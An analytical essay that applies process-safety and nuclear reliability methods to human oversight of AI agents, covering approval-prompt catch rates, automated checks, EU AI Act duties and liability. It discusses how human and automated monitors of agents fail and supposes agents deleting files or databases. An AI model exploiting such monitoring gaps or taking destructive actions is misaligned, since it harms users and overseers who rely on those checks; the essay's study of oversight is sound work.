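Independence is often the hardest of these to show. If the operator who overfilled the tank is also the one who hears the alarm, the guidance's simplest method gives no credit for the response, and the estimated overflow frequency is once in 190 years instead of once in 1,900. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges and Clark (2011) normally don't count anyone in the same workgroup as independent, including supervisors, because colleagues soon come to trust each other. In a presentation, HSE (2016) calls demonstrating an operator's independence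 "problematic" because the same person usually runs the process and guards against its failures.

Someone who supervises an AI agent can have the same difficulty. If the agent is about to delete the wrong files because the user's instruction was careless, the user is checking the result of their own mistake. The fuel storage guidance also includes the question of why a checker would notice an error that the first person missed, and it treats a check that relies on the same faulty information as having no benefit. A reviewer who reads only an agent's own summary of its work is making that kind of check.

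Experts disagree about how far below 0.1 a person's probability of failure can go. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical figure and 0.01 as the best achievable, at sites that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keep monitoring them. Bridges and Clark expect about 0.05 under ideal conditions but would normally round it up to 0.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm and its operator as a safety system that must meet BS EN 61511 in full if the claimed figure is below 0.1.

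The 0.1 figure is a limit on what a site may claim, and operators can do much worse. Bridges and Clark assume that a response will always fail if it isn't in the written procedure or if operators don't practise it often enough. They also estimate that fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, which would raise their ideal error rate of 0.05 to certain failure.

A site that relies on its own data is advised to have each operator practise the response about once a year. At that rate, one person would need 29 years without a miss to support a claim of 90 percent reliability, so sites group similar alarms.

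### No credit for the first half hour

Nuclear regulators also limit how soon a safety case may rely on a person. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop quickly, and a plant to need no human action for about 30 minutes after it alerts the operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) quotes similar international rules. Western European regulators also use 30 minutes for reactors but count from the fault rather than the alert. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

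ONR bases the half hour on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators cut back the emergency cooling within minutes because they believed the reactor had too much water. ONR doesn't base the half hour on measurements of how long operators take.

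Suppose operators need 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and another 15 to fix it. A real crew might finish after 35 minutes, but the analyst has to assume that they start the repair at minute 30 and finish at minute 45. If the repair has to be finished sooner, the designer has to automate the response or give the operators more time, for example with a larger supply of cooling water. If the diagnosis alone would take 40 minutes, the analyst can't count on any action before minute 40.

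Operators may still act during the first half hour. They can start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is working correctly. The plant can therefore benefit from quick action by the crew without depending on it. Similarly, a company can give the supervisor of an AI system a stop button without relying on its use in the safety case.

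ONR accepts exceptions where the task is simple. A crane driver is already controlling the load, gets a clear signal, and can always make the crane safe by stopping it. Someone who watches one AI agent make one change, and can safely stop it at any point, is in a similar position. Supervising forty agents and having to work out which one is misbehaving is more like the reactor crew's job.

The 30-minute figure was meant for complex plants, and there is no reason to think it is right for AI. But it rests on the principle that something automatic has to keep the system safe until a person can realistically respond, and that applies to AI too. An approval prompt does this by holding the action, while a dashboard warning doesn't if the agent can delete a database before anyone reads it.

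### What an approval prompt is worth

Engineers often express a safeguard's value as a risk-reduction factor, the number of times less often harm occurs with the safeguard than without it:

risk-reduction factor = 1 / PFD = 1 / (1 − catch rate)

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers gives this figure for approval prompts and for the automated check that replaced them.

| Safeguard | Dangers missed | Risk-reduction factor |
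|---|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm, at the usual limit | 10% | 10 |
| Testers answering approval prompts | 86.4% | 1.16 |
| Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts | About 95% | 1.05 |
| Automated check, on the same commands | 11.0% | 9.1 |
| Testers and automated check together | 10.4% | 9.6 |

If a designer assumed the usual failure probability of 0.1 for these testers, harm would get through more than eight times as often as the safety case predicted. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't meet all the conditions for claiming 0.1 anyway. It meets the condition on time, but a dangerous request looks much like a harmless one, users seldom have a written procedure to follow, and a user's own instruction may have caused the problem.

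Multiplying the testers' factor by the automated check's, as layer-of-protection analysis does, would give a combined factor of 10.5. The actual figure is 9.6, because their misses overlapped. If two good safeguards have the same blind spots, multiplying their factors could greatly exaggerate the protection.

Using these factors to compare risk also assumes that all dangers are equally harmful. Suppose that 99 dangerous commands would each cost $1,000 and one would cost $1 million. A check that stopped 89 of the $1,000 commands but missed the $1 million one would have a catch rate of 89 percent, yet reduce the total loss only from $1,099,000 to $1,010,000, a factor of 1.09.

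The comparison also assumes that a blocked agent doesn't cause the same harm another way, that people don't give an agent riskier work because they trust the check, and that the test commands resemble the dangers in real use. The last assumption makes a large difference. The first version of Anthropic's check missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, so it reduced the number that got through by a factor of only 1.2. An improved version missed 7 percent of a set of artificial attacks from the AI safety company Apollo Research, a reduction by a factor of about 14. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to improve the check, so the second figure may be too favourable.

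Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how often dangers arise as well as on the risk-reduction factor. HSE uses probability of failure on demand for safeguards needed no more than about once a year, and failures per hour for those needed more often. If a company's agents attempt one dangerous action a day, about 315 of the 365 a year would get through at the testers' catch rate, compared with about 40 with the automated check. If the company could tolerate only one in ten years, it would need a total factor of 3,650. Adding a fully independent reviewer with the usual factor of 10 to the automated check would still let about four a year through. The company would have to prevent most of the dangers from arising, for example by removing the agents' access to live systems.

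### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems don't set a figure for how well a person has to perform. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely.

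The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since people in the Bahner experiment checked more thoroughly after seeing the software fail than after only being warned. Including realistic failures in overseers' training could be a more useful way for a provider to comply than adding a warning to the manual.

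Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support matter as much as training, because a reviewer whose manager complains about every refusal will soon refuse less often.

The Act comes closest to a numerical requirement in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act doesn't specify how many false matches these reviewers have to catch.

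These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
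| Systems built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists a later deadline of August 2030 for certain systems intended for public authorities. Most coding agents fall outside these categories, so the Act's oversight duties won't usually cover the approval prompts for which the evidence is clearest.

The Omnibus also relaxed a broader training duty. Providers and deployers of all AI systems formerly had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. A separate, stricter rule requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

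Organisations have had little official help in showing that their oversight is effective. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply is to follow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, a company can't escape the high-risk category by adding a person to the process. Technical standards were meant to give providers practical ways to comply, but the Omnibus cites delays in preparing them as a reason for changing the law.

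Until there is an official test, an organisation can model its claim on those used in process safety. For example, it might claim that reviewers who receive no more than 20 escalations a shift stop at least 90 percent of unauthorised deletions within ten minutes. It would attach the planted-fault results and set a date for repeating the test. The claim would lapse before that date if the model, the screen or the workload changed. A regulator could not check a statement such as "a trained person reviews all outputs" in the same way.

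### Whether the law should rely on a person

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests people can't do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies still reassure the public, so a government can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

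The evidence on approval prompts supports the first part of this argument, though Green mostly wrote about officials who use algorithms to judge people, for example in criminal justice, and not about people who watch for rare faults. It's harder to show that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems, because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the rule. An agency under pressure to cut costs might have adopted the algorithm with no human check.

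Under Green's proposal, which doesn't remove people from decisions, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Nuclear regulation already puts the burden of proof in a similar place. If a safety case can't support the reliability it claims for the operators, ONR expects the designer to change the plant or how it runs, or to reduce the claim.

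There are good reasons to keep a person involved even if they catch few errors. People need a way to contest decisions about themselves, and EU data protection law gives them a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. An official who hears an appeal has a specific complaint to investigate, and often new information from the person affected, so they don't have to notice one bad case among thousands. But appeals come after the decision and only from people who know about it and have time to object, and few people will appeal against a mistake in their favour.

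Accountability also requires someone who can explain a decision and has the power to change it, but that person doesn't have to be the reviewer. The manager who chose the system, set the number of reviews per hour and saw the test results had more control over the outcome than a reviewer approving their sixtieth request of the afternoon.

The case for relying on a person is strongest in situations that nobody foresaw. An automated check may miss a danger unlike any its designers considered, but a person can notice one without being told to look for it, as the student did who became suspicious of an AI agent's contribution to an open-source project. Since nobody can count on a person to step in this way, the nuclear approach fits this case well. It gives people the information and authority to intervene, but makes the system safe enough without them.

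### Who is responsible when attention was never realistic

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Holding her partly responsible was reasonable because she had been watching a video, but Uber's decisions about staffing, supervision and software also contributed to the crash. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

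The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who oversees the system. But *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm. This gives a provider a reason to write demanding instructions. If the manual tells the overseer to examine every output carefully, and the deployer sends 100 outputs an hour, the overseer has 36 seconds for each and will almost inevitably break the rule.

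A fair investigator would therefore ask whether a competent, attentive person could have prevented the harm with the same screen, workload and time. If not, the fault lies with whoever designed or staffed the system. Blame is harder to assign when an attentive person could have responded but most people's attention would have lapsed by then. An employer that relies on months of unbroken attention has good reason to expect lapses, and it can change the job much more easily than the employee can. But an overseer who ignores a clear alarm to watch a video still bears some of the blame.

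Planted-fault results would be useful evidence in such a case. If nine in ten trained reviewers missed the same kind of danger, it would be hard to call one reviewer's miss unusually careless. The same results would show that the employer knew its safeguard didn't work. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer not to test its reviewers, which is a reason for regulators to require the tests.

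Product liability law gives companies some incentive to design for inattentive people. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. If a defect contributed to the harm, an overseer's failure to act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes that person. The manufacturer can still argue that the product would have been safe under proper supervision and so wasn't defective. That argument would be weaker if the manufacturer's own tests had shown that most supervisors miss the danger.

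The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, so a company couldn't use it to claim compensation if its AI agent deleted its production database. Responsibility for that loss would depend largely on the contract with the agent's provider, so a customer should find out before signing whether the contract treats a click on "approve" as acceptance of everything that follows.
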